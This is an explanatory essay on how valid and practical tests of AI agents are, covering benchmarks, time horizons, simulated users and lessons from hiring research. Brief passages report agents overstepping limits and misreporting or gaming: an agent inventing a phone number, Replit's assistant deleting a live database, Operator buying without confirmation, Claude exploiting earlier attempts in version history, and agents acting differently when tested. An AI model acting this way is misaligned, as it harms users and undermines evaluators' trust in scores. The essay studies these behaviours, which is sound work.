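# Validity and practicality in testing AI agents on long, messy tasks

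## What makes a test of an AI agent valid, and what makes it practical?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take many steps and use tools towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open files, run programs, send messages, look at the results and choose its next step, sometimes for hours. The boundary is a matter of degree. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues) counts a system as more "agentic" the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs and the more the model decides the order of the steps.

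Developers test AI agents to find out whether a new version is better than the last. Companies test them before handing over work, and safety researchers want to learn early what agents can do and how they act when nobody checks each step. Most tests of earlier language models had one question and one reply. Much of the work people now give agents is different, because the goal may be vague, other people may be involved, and mistakes may affect live systems. Including these features makes a test slow, expensive and hard to repeat. The test becomes cheap enough to run a thousand times if they are left out, but it is then less clear how the score relates to the work.

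### One task, from instruction to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example with all the parts of a typical test. A program has a security flaw that can let someone log in with an empty password field, and the agent has to fix it. That instruction, together with its criteria for success, is the task.

A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model. It provides tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, keeps track of what has happened so far, and returns each result so the model can choose its next action. The test environment is whatever the agent acts on. In the login task, this is the program's code, its software tests and its security log. Other environments can include accounts, databases and simulated people. The agent reads the login code, changes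 it and runs the tests. If the tests fail because the change broke something else, the agent tries again before stopping.

A grader then turns the result into a score. In Anthropic's example, two software tests check that the program refuses an empty password and a missing one. This is called automatic grading because a program decides the result without human judgement. The example also uses other graders, including a check that the log recorded the blocked login and a second AI model that judges the quality of the code against written criteria. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method, which testers run in the same way on many agents. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of reported faults from public Python projects. A fix counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

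An agent's score depends on the tasks, the grading and the scaffold as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. It scored 95% after staff at Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and the grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Suppose the agent passes every check on the login task. Readers might draw different conclusions from the same score: that the agent can fix this fault, that it is good at security work, or that a company can let it work on its login code unsupervised. Only the first conclusion has much evidence behind it.

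Testing specialists treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that a test itself is neither valid nor invalid. He held that people need to support the meaning they give its scores and keep checking whether that meaning carries over to new groups and settings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. Given enough fresh test items, a benchmark score supports an estimate of how a model would do on more items from the same source. Any stronger conclusion needs further assumptions, with evidence for them.

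With agents, people mostly want to draw one of three conclusions.

To show that agent A is better than agent B, a tester needs to run both on the same tasks under the same conditions, enough times that luck does not determine which ranks higher. The tasks can be fairly artificial, provided the artificiality does not favour one agent. Benchmarks suit this purpose. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that two runs of one agent can differ by more than two agents do, which makes one-off trials unsuitable for such comparisons.

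One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task at all. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. A failure would have been weaker evidence, because agents can also be stopped by obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a usage limit.

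A tester needs many runs to conclude that an agent will do a task dependably in use. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Testers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it consistently. Their consistency measure for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so it means little without the success rate.

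Repeating an identical run shows only how much results vary by chance, so Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts unattended.

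### Construct, external validity and reliability

The construct is the ability or tendency that a tester wants to measure. A benchmark can look sensible and still fail to measure its construct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a trial with an agent that analyses scientific data. The researchers asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. They altered the data to support a different answer but left the benchmark's answer key unchanged. An agent that gave the original answer still got full marks, and one that followed the data got zero. If the construct was the use of evidence, the score did not measure it.

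External validity is how far a result holds in settings other than the test. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave an example in January 2026. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating it than on the software and research tasks METR first used. Someone who knew only the software result would have greatly overestimated how well the same agents could do office work.

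Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the test, the grading or the run. It is separate from the dependability of the agent, which is what people mean by a "reliable agent". τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses a second AI model to play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Anyone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could mistake a gap of that size for progress. Even high reliability would not have made the score valid. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes agreement under the same conditions from agreement with what a measure is meant to capture, and a grader can have the first without the second.

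### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Tests can measure an AI system's capability or its propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines as what the system can do and what it tends to do. The App Store trial gave evidence of both. The agent published the app, but it invented a phone number for Apple's review process along the way. A grader that checked only whether the app was live would have recorded a success and missed the invented number.

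Tests of ability and tests of behaviour need nearly opposite conditions. A tester measuring ability removes obstacles and encourages the agent's best effort, but behaviour has to be tested in the circumstances of real use, because the agent's tendencies depend on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will meet, the more it has to rely on tests of ability. Results also have to be interpreted differently, because one success proves an ability, but a hundred well-behaved runs do not rule out a rare and serious lapse.

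### What a test costs

Practicality is how cheap, fast, safe and repeatable a test is to build and run. These qualities can vary independently, so calling a test "expensive" is usually too vague.

Building the tasks is a fixed cost, the same however many agents take the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study behind METR's time horizons. To estimate how long the tasks take people, known as the human baseline, they used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours.

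Each run also costs money. The App Store trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and almost all the rest went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A trial in which agents wrote a C compiler, a large piece of system software, cost about $20,000. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, which came to about 1,360 runs per agent. At $1,000 a run, that would cost roughly $1.4 million per agent.

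When a program cannot grade a task, people have to. In a side experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues had people score proposed changes by hand. Outside contractors took an average of 8 minutes per run, while the code's maintainers took 3.5. The maintainers' scores also agreed much better, with correlations of 88–91% compared with 50–60% for the contractors. Good grading depended on already knowing the project, which limits the number of people who can do it.

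A test that is affordable can still be too slow or too dangerous. Anthropic notes that comparing two versions of an agent on live users can take days or weeks. That is too slow for checking every small change. Rabanser and colleagues list incidents outside the laboratory in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A tester who works with live systems has to supervise the agent closely or restrict what it can access, and the restrictions make the test less like the job.

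Finally, repeatability requires every run to start from the same clean state. This is hard to ensure even in a closed environment. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude had gained an advantage by reading traces of earlier attempts in a project's version history. Testers can't reset the open internet, so a test run there a year later is in effect a different test.

### Long tasks and messy tasks

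Descriptions of realistic work often pair "long-running" with "messy", but these are separate properties. A task is long when it takes many connected steps or many hours. It is messy when goals are unclear, information is missing, conditions change, other people are involved, or mistakes have serious consequences.

A long task can be tidy. One task in METR's set, which takes a skilled person eight hours, is to rewrite a tool that simulates financial trades so that it runs on graphics chips, with the goal of making it thirty times faster while keeping every function intact. The work is hard, but the goal is clear and a program can check whether it has been met. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the individual decisions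 as simple.

Short tasks can be messy. One task in METR's own code was to write simple comments in ten files. Maintainers did it in under five minutes, an outside contractor needed about an hour and a half, and the models of the time failed in all 30 runs. The models knew the tools but seemed to struggle with the wider context of the project, which the maintainers already knew. Wang and colleagues describe another small task, in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Most of the run's 22 minutes resulted from this failure, so the length of a run is a poor guide to the length of a task.

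To measure messiness, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features, such as a changing environment or mistakes that nobody can undo. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, the success rate of models up to mid-2025 was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. The raters had picked features that they expected to trouble models, which may exaggerate the effect. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so lower success on them could be due to length or messiness. A change that makes a task messier for people also doesn't always make it messier for agents. When the researchers scrambled the file names in a search task, human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the original wording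 had led it to search for a phrase that was not there.

### The trade-off

In the same January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that benchmark design involves "inherent tradeoffs between realism, diversity, fixed costs (implementation), and variable costs". By variable costs, he meant how easy the benchmark is to run. Realism raises one of these costs or the other. Using live services and real people makes every run more expensive, while convincing replicas are cheaper to run but expensive to build. A tester who can't afford either on a large scale can use a handful of realistic tasks, but the benchmark is then less diverse, and it becomes hard to tell whether a result reflects the agent or the few tasks it was given.

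τ-bench is a good place to see what repeatability removes. Customer service has customers in it, who are slow, cost money to recruit and never behave the same way twice. By giving an AI model a written goal and letting it play the customer, the benchmark's designers made 165 airline and retail tasks that anyone can run as often as they like. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people back: 451 participants took the customer's part, with the same agent and the same automatic grading. Next to them the simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied all their details at the outset, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake where a person would have objected. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. What the designers had taken out, in other words, was a good part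 of the job.

A tester also cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors run in both directions. In a sample of 18 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this shift towards the middle is probably chance, since the study sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. Neither study fully reproduced the real setting, because the participants, mostly crowd workers from the online platform Prolific, were acting out written instructions rather than trying to solve problems of their own.

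## Why is a test environment never the same as the real setting?

Besides using customers who never object, testers have to change much else about a job before they can run the same piece of work repeatedly. Most of these changes remove some difficulty, so test scores are often too high. But testers also take away things that help an agent at work, such as a colleague to ask, and some of their changes add difficulties that the job does not have.

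Even a fairly realistic test differs from the real setting in both directions. In 2026 a team at Alibaba.com, a marketplace for trade between businesses, released RealReplicaBench, a benchmark of 107 e-commerce tasks. *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, an article by the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 on how often agents fail at real work, describes one of the tasks. Dana, a purchasing manager, returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a project for aluminium laptop stands forward that same day. The requirements are spread across ten emails, and the quantity changed along the way. Some of the twenty suppliers write under several names and addresses, while others are different companies with nearly identical names. The agent has to find the qualified supplier with the lowest delivered cost per unit, label its quote, flag three suspicious emails that ask for payment to a new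 account, save a draft reply, set up a meeting and write a summary in a fixed format. A program then checks the mailbox, the drafts, the calendar and the summary.

### Context and goals

Dana's agent can find what it needs in the mailbox if it searches well enough, but a lot of useful knowledge at work isn't in any mailbox. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge "context", meaning information that experienced employees use on a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. In their example, the maintainer of a software package can guess the cause of a fault from earlier faults, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

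Testers mostly deal with context by choosing tasks that need little of it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR confirmed that the instructions were sufficient by having a person complete each task at least once. Agents score higher on self-contained tasks than they would on a typical task in the middle of a large project. A test can also understate an agent's ability, because an agent that has worked at a company for months may have notes from earlier jobs and access to old messages, and in a test it usually starts with neither.

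According to *ClawForge* (2026), most interactive benchmarks start from a clean state, whereas real folders contain half-finished work and files that contradict one another. Its command-line tasks include such conflicts, and leading models' performance on them varied widely.

Goals are clearer in tests because someone must decide in advance what counts as success. Kwa and colleagues say that automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Clearer goals usually help the agent, since working out what the client wants is often the hardest part of a job. But automatic scoring hurts an agent that produces sensible work in a form the grader does not accept. A manager could accept the same work as it is, or explain what to change.

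### Other people and changing conditions

Dana's agent saves its answer to the supplier as a draft, so it never has to deal with a supplier who haggles, misunderstands or goes quiet for two days. METR's tasks also involve no other agents, and Kwa and colleagues expect that having to coordinate or compete with others would make the tasks harder. Leaving people out therefore tends to raise the score, but it can also lower it, because people help agents too. 数字生命卡兹克 points out that RealReplicaBench runs without any human help, while in everyday use a person and an agent often share the work, so the real completion rate should be somewhat higher.

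Most test environments also change only when the agent acts. In a real mailbox, a supplier might withdraw a quote after the agent has compared prices. A static test doesn't penalize an agent for never rechecking its earlier findings. Changes can also help the agent, such as when a colleague repairs a broken server while the agent is still looking for a workaround.

Designers can build change into a simulation, but only the kinds of change they think of. In *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent runs several online stores for 365 simulated days, with rounds of negotiation and sudden market events. The market is deterministic, so testers can give every agent the same conditions.

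### Mistakes and shared resources

Few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues explain that this was partly to reduce the cost of timing people on them, since a person who fails after one slip must be paid but provides no usable time. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues found in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* that existing online shopping benchmarks check whether the agent fulfilled the request but ignore risks such as a wrong purchase or a deleted address. An agent can therefore do damage along the way and still get full marks.

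RealReplicaBench errs in the other direction. Dana's task has 42 checks in 23 groups, and the agent scores nothing unless every group passes. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each group would pass the whole task only 63% of the time. 数字生命卡兹克 defends the rule by arguing that one wrong step can lose an order. Some wrong steps can, but the agent scores zero for a wrong meeting date, which a colleague could correct in a minute, just as it does for a missed fraud attempt.

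Resources are usually more plentiful in a test. Kwa and colleagues say that few of their tasks require careful use of anything scarce. At a company, an agent may share a budget, a computing quota and its colleagues' patience with other agents, and two agents may edit the same file. Some effects appear only when many businesses use similar agents. In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (2026), Kuo Zhang, the president of Alibaba.com, warns that the agents' mistakes could become correlated, so that inaccurate listings multiply and many businesses miss the same signs of fraud. A test that runs one agent at a time cannot detect this. Computing can be more limited in a test, however, because testers cap how much each run may use, whereas a company with a valuable job might let the agent continue.

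### CAPTCHAs, rate limits and other obstacles

A closed test environment has no CAPTCHAs, login codes or limits on how many requests a visitor may send. An agent that scores well there may get stuck on real websites, so the score is too high as an estimate of how well the agent will work on the open web.

Live tests can instead make an agent look less able than it would be in real use. TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench* consists of 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, and the top score in May 2026 was 33.3%. A company that wanted an agent to do one of these tasks every day could prevent some failures by arranging an account, a higher limit or direct access to the site's data. For a private user with no such arrangement, those failures are a fair part of the result. The tester has to record why each run failed, because the success rate alone does not show which failures an arrangement would prevent.

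### How choosing testable tasks narrows a test

These changes affect the tasks that get into a test, but many tasks never get in. According to 数字生命卡兹克, the Alibaba.com team began with about 1.6 million complete conversations and organised them into 200,000 workflows. It condensed these into about 2,000 with high commercial value, then chose 107 that testers could reproduce and whose outcome they could judge. Zhang gives the same figures for the conversations, the records of agents' work and the final tasks, though he calls the benchmark CommerceAgentBench.

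Condensing the 200,000 jobs probably merged many that were alike, so it would be misleading to say that the team threw away all but 107. The last step is more revealing, because only about one in 19 of the valuable workflows became a task, and the two criteria for choosing them concern the tester's needs, not the customer's. A program can't easily judge the outcome of a job such as deciding how hard to press a supplier, or whether to keep one that is cheap but often late. Agents might do worse on such jobs, or the jobs might only be harder to grade, but nobody can tell which without scores for the other 1,900 or so workflows.

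This limits what a buyer can do with the results. The best model completed 65 of the 107 tasks in the blogger's account and 66 (61.7%) in Zhang's. Zhang recommends handing over the kinds of work with high pass rates and keeping a person on unusual compliance questions, complicated negotiations and exceptions. The advice is sensible, but exceptions are among the jobs that a filter for reproducibility is most likely to remove, so the benchmark offers the least guidance on the work where a buyer needs it most. Zhang also reports that different models led in different categories, but some of those differences may be luck. The seven categories average only about 15 tasks each, so one task moves a category's score by six or seven percentage points.

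The choice of scaffold also mattered. Only two models passed more than half the tasks with Pi, an open-source scaffold, but six did with the scaffold from Accio, Alibaba.com's own commerce agent. The difference may fairly reflect what a specialised product adds, but the company that sells the product also wrote the test.

*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* uses real freelance jobs, but filters them in a similar way. Its designers kept fixed-price jobs with a single milestone that had ended in accepted work, and used an automated check to remove those that seemed infeasible for an agent. They then checked a smaller set by hand and made sure it contained no personal data. The jobs vary widely, covering 572 types of task and paying between $35 and $250 on average, but a job that the client redefined halfway through, or that ended in a dispute, is unlikely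 to appear. The filter favours work whose scope was clear from the start, which probably raises the scores.

Benchmarks across the field show the same narrowing. Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped 43 benchmarks onto US occupations and found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most employment and economic value are in other kinds of work. Programming is convenient to test because a tester can copy a project, reset it and grade the result with software tests.

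### METR's attempt to measure messiness

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating tasks for messiness on 16 features. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on this rating, and among tasks of similar length, agents succeeded less often on the messier ones. The researchers also split the tasks into a tidier and a messier half and compared successive models on each. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both halves, with no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

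In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, where no model in the study succeeded more than 30% of the time. METR's well-known graph instead plots time horizons calculated from all the tasks together. Witkin's reason is that METR itself describes messiness as one way its tasks differ from real work.

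He has a good case about how capable those models were at the time. Someone deciding in early 2025 whether to give an agent untidy work would have learned more from the 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks than from the overall figure. But 30% was not the success rate on real work either. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, which accounts for some of the failures. And even METR's messiest tasks were less messy than writing a good research paper, so the result could easily have been worse on ordinary projects.

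The similar trends matter more for the pace of progress, which was METR's main interest. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If messiness made it ten times shorter for every model, agents would reach any given level a little over three doublings later, or about two years. Slower doubling would change a forecast much more. Starting from OpenAI's o1 model, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the time horizon would delay agents that can do month-long tasks by about 0.6 years, whereas doubling the time between doublings would delay them by 4.8 years. The similar trends are evidence against such a slowdown, at least for tasks up to moderate messiness. They do not show how well an agent does at any one time, or whether progress was equally fast on work messier than anything in the set.

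Witkin also doubts that the errors are the same size for short and long tasks. He suspects that people with the right expertise would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's participants did, but the short ones only slightly faster. If he is right, METR has overestimated both the length of the long tasks and the growth in time horizons. METR has a little evidence on this from its own code.

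### What METR's own repository showed about context

Kwa and colleagues studied a handful of real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. The maintainers solved them as part of their work, and outside contractors who tried some of the same issues took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could have used it.

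GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also attempted the issues. They did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict, so the contractors are the better comparison. A model with a time horizon of one hour could complete half of the tasks that take a capable newcomer an hour. On issues like these, someone who already knew the code might need only 3 to 12 minutes for the same work. An employer who reads "one hour" as an hour of an employee's time would expect far too much of the model.

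Witkin goes too far in treating the gap as near-certain proof that METR's human times are inflated across the benchmark as a whole. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little context, while the repository issues were ordinary work that nobody had adapted in that way. A maintainer's advantage should be much smaller on a self-contained task. Some inflation is still likely. When METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that people spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. On short tasks, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

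The repository results do not support his suspicion about long tasks, either. The contractors were 14 to 18 times slower than maintainers on issues that took maintainers 5 minutes, but only about 5.5 times slower on the one that took 20 minutes. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only four comparisons and one of the solutions was unsatisfactory.

The contractors and models had similar results but tended to fail for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the tools, while the models mainly did not understand the wider project. An employer can provide some of that missing context by giving the agent access to old discussions, design notes and past fixes. A test without those materials shows how an agent would perform when new to the project, and may underestimate how well it would perform with them.

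### ShellBench and untidy workspaces

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, restores some of what earlier tests removed. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) describes 100 everyday tasks in which the agent gets a short request and a workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. The foundation and its partners tested 13 models with five scaffolds. The best, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, completed about six tasks in ten.

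The failures resemble those in a real office. In 51% of them, the agent left out information, and in 87% of those cases it had already found what it left out. A test with a precise request would probably have missed many of these omissions, because the request would have listed what the answer had to include. Rubio-Licht reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 75% in one test but 49% when the testers repeated it two more times.

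ShellBench comes closer to the real setting in how clear the goal is and how tidy the starting state is, but other parts of the environment stay fixed. A calendar export does not change when a colleague moves a meeting. An agent that misreads a receipt does not pay anybody the wrong amount, because it is working with a folder of receipts rather than a bank account. Comparing 13 models fairly requires giving each of them the same materials, which is difficult in a workplace that other people are using.

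### Tests in live settings

A tester could try to avoid these differences by running the test where the work happens. METR's repository check came close, since the issues were real and the code's own maintainers scored the solutions. But the maintainers had to solve the issues anyway, so nothing depended on what the agents produced.

*ClawBench* removes the real stakes in a different way. The agent works on live websites, but the test software intercepts the final web request that would place the order or submit the form. This prevents hundreds of unwanted purchases, and also means that no shop ever queries a strange order and the agent never has to put a mistake right.

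Testers who let an agent's actions have real consequences will usually want somebody to watch it. If that person steps in, as happened in the App Store trial, the agent can succeed at a task it would have failed unattended. Safety restrictions can make an agent fail by blocking a method it would normally be free to use. The agent may also act differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Finally, the result applies only to the week in which the test was run.

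A company comes closest to matching the real setting when it grades the records of jobs its agent has already done instead of building a test environment. The customers, stakes and amount of supervision are then those of real use. But the records show what the agent did in the past, which can matter if the company has since changed the model or wants to give it new work. They also leave out every job that people did not trust the agent to do.

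## What can AI evaluators learn from exams and hiring?

Employers have the same gap in their records. They see how well the people they hired do the job, but never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Psychologists who study exams and hiring have worked on this kind of problem for more than a century. They have precise terms for what can go wrong when people use a score to make a decision, and a great deal of data on how well tests predict job performance. Much of this applies to AI agents, but some depends on facts about people that do not hold for software.

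### Messick's two threats

Messick described two ways in which a score can mislead. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This second problem can make a test too hard, as when a poor reader who knows the history sits a history exam written in convoluted prose, or too easy, as when a pianist in a sight-reading exam has already practised the piece.

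Agent tests have the same faults. τ-bench leaves out part of customer service because its simulated customers rarely object to anything. Faulty tasks and grading made CORE-Bench harder for reasons unrelated to the skill it was meant to measure. Another test became easier for an irrelevant reason when Claude found traces of earlier attempts in a project's version history. A model whose training data included the test has an advantage like the pianist's.

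Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the test. A heavy reading load distorts a measure of historical knowledge, but Messick points out that it belongs in a test meant to predict success at something that needs both reading and knowledge. Similarly, a strict output format is a flaw in a test of an agent's research ability, but a fair requirement if the agent's job is to produce files for another program to read.

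Realistic tests can also contain irrelevant clues to the right answer. Messick thought such clues especially important in "authentic" simulations, because context supplies hints that make a complex task manageable. In an invented mailbox, for example, someone has chosen every message for a purpose. If the only messages about a new bank account are fraudulent, an agent can get full marks by flagging every such message. At a real company, where suppliers do sometimes change banks, the same habit would hold up genuine payments.

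Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment, and reducing one can increase the other. Moving a shopping test from a replica to a live website restores changing pages and sold-out products, but also adds blocks against automated visitors. An evaluator has to work out whether each of these influences raises or lowers the score.

To find out how people reach their answers, Messick suggested questioning them afterwards or having them think aloud. This is easier with agents in one respect, because testers usually have a record of every command and message. They can often use it to see whether an agent succeeded because of a stray clue or failed because of a blocked page.

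### Kane's chain from performance to decision

Evaluators can use an approach from the testing theorist Michael Kane to decide where to look for Messick's threats. Kane treats the use of a score as an argument that leads from what the test taker did, through a series of inferences, to a decision. The use is valid if the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing with simulations, sets out the kinds of evidence that support the inferences. τ-bench illustrates what each inference assumes.

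**From performance to score.** When a conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state the designers marked as correct. This assumes that the final database shows how well the agent did. An agent that rightly refuses a refund leaves the database unchanged, but so does one that does nothing, and a rude agent can pass as easily as a polite one. People could test the assumption by reading a sample of conversations and comparing their judgments with the program's scores.

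**From score to expected score on similar tasks.** The designers wrote 165 tasks and could have written a different 165. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the choice of tasks alone leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even if the tasks were a random draw from all those they might have written. The choice of model to play the customer adds further uncertainty. More tasks, more runs and several different simulators would strengthen this inference.

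**From expected score to real-world performance.** This step assumes that an agent that does well with simulated customers will do well with real ones. Zhou and colleagues tested part of this assumption when they replaced the simulated customers with people, and found that the agent succeeded less often. No number of extra runs with the simulator could have revealed this.

**From real-world performance to decision.** A shop that knows for certain that an agent will handle 90% of requests correctly still has to decide whether to let it issue refunds unsupervised. It probably should if most of the errors are needlessly long replies, but probably not if most are refunds to the wrong account, unless the current staff make that mistake more often.

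Separating these steps makes the conflict between cheap tests and realistic ones clearer. Short tasks with automatic grading strengthen the second step, because a tester can run many of them, but everything the designers removed to make them short and gradable weakens the third. A month's trial in a real shop is stronger on the third step because it is much closer to real use, but it is weaker on the second, since one shop in one month may be a poor guide to other shops. An evaluator should therefore spend money on the weakest step, because a hundred more runs of a benchmark add little if nobody has checked how it relates to real use.

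### How unreliable measures hide a real relation

To check that relation, an evaluator could take a number of agents, record each one's benchmark score and some measure of its success in real use, and calculate the correlation. A correlation of 0 means that the benchmark predicts nothing, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. But both measures contain random error, and as DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) explain, random error makes relationships look weaker than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

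observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × outcome reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between the agents. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two measures (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (their spreads). If the random errors in the two measures are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance but increase both standard deviations, which makes the correlation smaller.

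Suppose the true correlation between test scores and performance in use is 0.6, the test's reliability is 0.8 and the outcome measure's is 0.5. The evaluator will then observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. If both measures follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen agents is also the better one in use about 70% of the time when the correlation is 0.6, and about 62% of the time when it is 0.38. An evaluator who saw only the lower correlation might abandon a useful benchmark when the main fault was in how the company measured real use.

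An outcome reliability of 0.5 is realistic. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the agreement between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee at 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for other jobs. Counting output is more reliable when the job produces something countable. Measurements of supermarket cashiers' speed had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four weeks combined.

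An evaluator can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true relation. Hiring researchers usually correct for error in the outcome but not in the test, because an employer has to use the test with all its flaws. In the example, dividing 0.38 by √0.5 gives about 0.54. The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. When Sackett and colleagues found a lower figure for the reliability of managers' ratings, that alone raised their estimate from 0.29 to 0.33 for assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs go through simulated exercises. They had good grounds for the change, but an evaluator who guesses a low reliability can make almost any test look better.

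The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the same AI model grades both the benchmark and the real work, and it gives higher scores to long answers, agents that write long answers will gain on both measures. The observed correlation may then be too high.

### What hiring tests predict

Hiring researchers have made this comparison between test and outcome thousands of times. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of the results that became a standard reference. They measured each method's validity by its correlation with overall job performance, after corrections. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, had a validity of 0.54. Structured interviews, in which all applicants answer the same planned questions, and tests of general cognitive ability both had a validity of 0.51.

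In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that many of these figures were too high. The last column below shows the range of validity across settings, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range across settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
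| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General cognitive tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

For work samples, the drop from 0.54 to 0.33 means the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker about 61% of the time instead of 68%. That is still useful to a company that hires hundreds of people, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

Work samples, the method most like the job, no longer come first. The difference between 0.42 and 0.33 may not mean much, since the estimates come from different studies and the ranges overlap, but it should make evaluators wary of assuming that a test predicts work because it resembles work. A work sample covers an hour or two, while an interviewer who asks an applicant to describe a project that went wrong is drawing, however imperfectly, on years of work.

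Sackett and colleagues count both methods as samples of job behaviour and contrast them with signs, such as intelligence or personality scores. On average, methods designed for a specific job predicted performance better than general ones. For agents, this favours tests based on the specific work over general exams. It also favours reading records of an agent's past jobs, which is the closest equivalent to asking a job candidate about past work.

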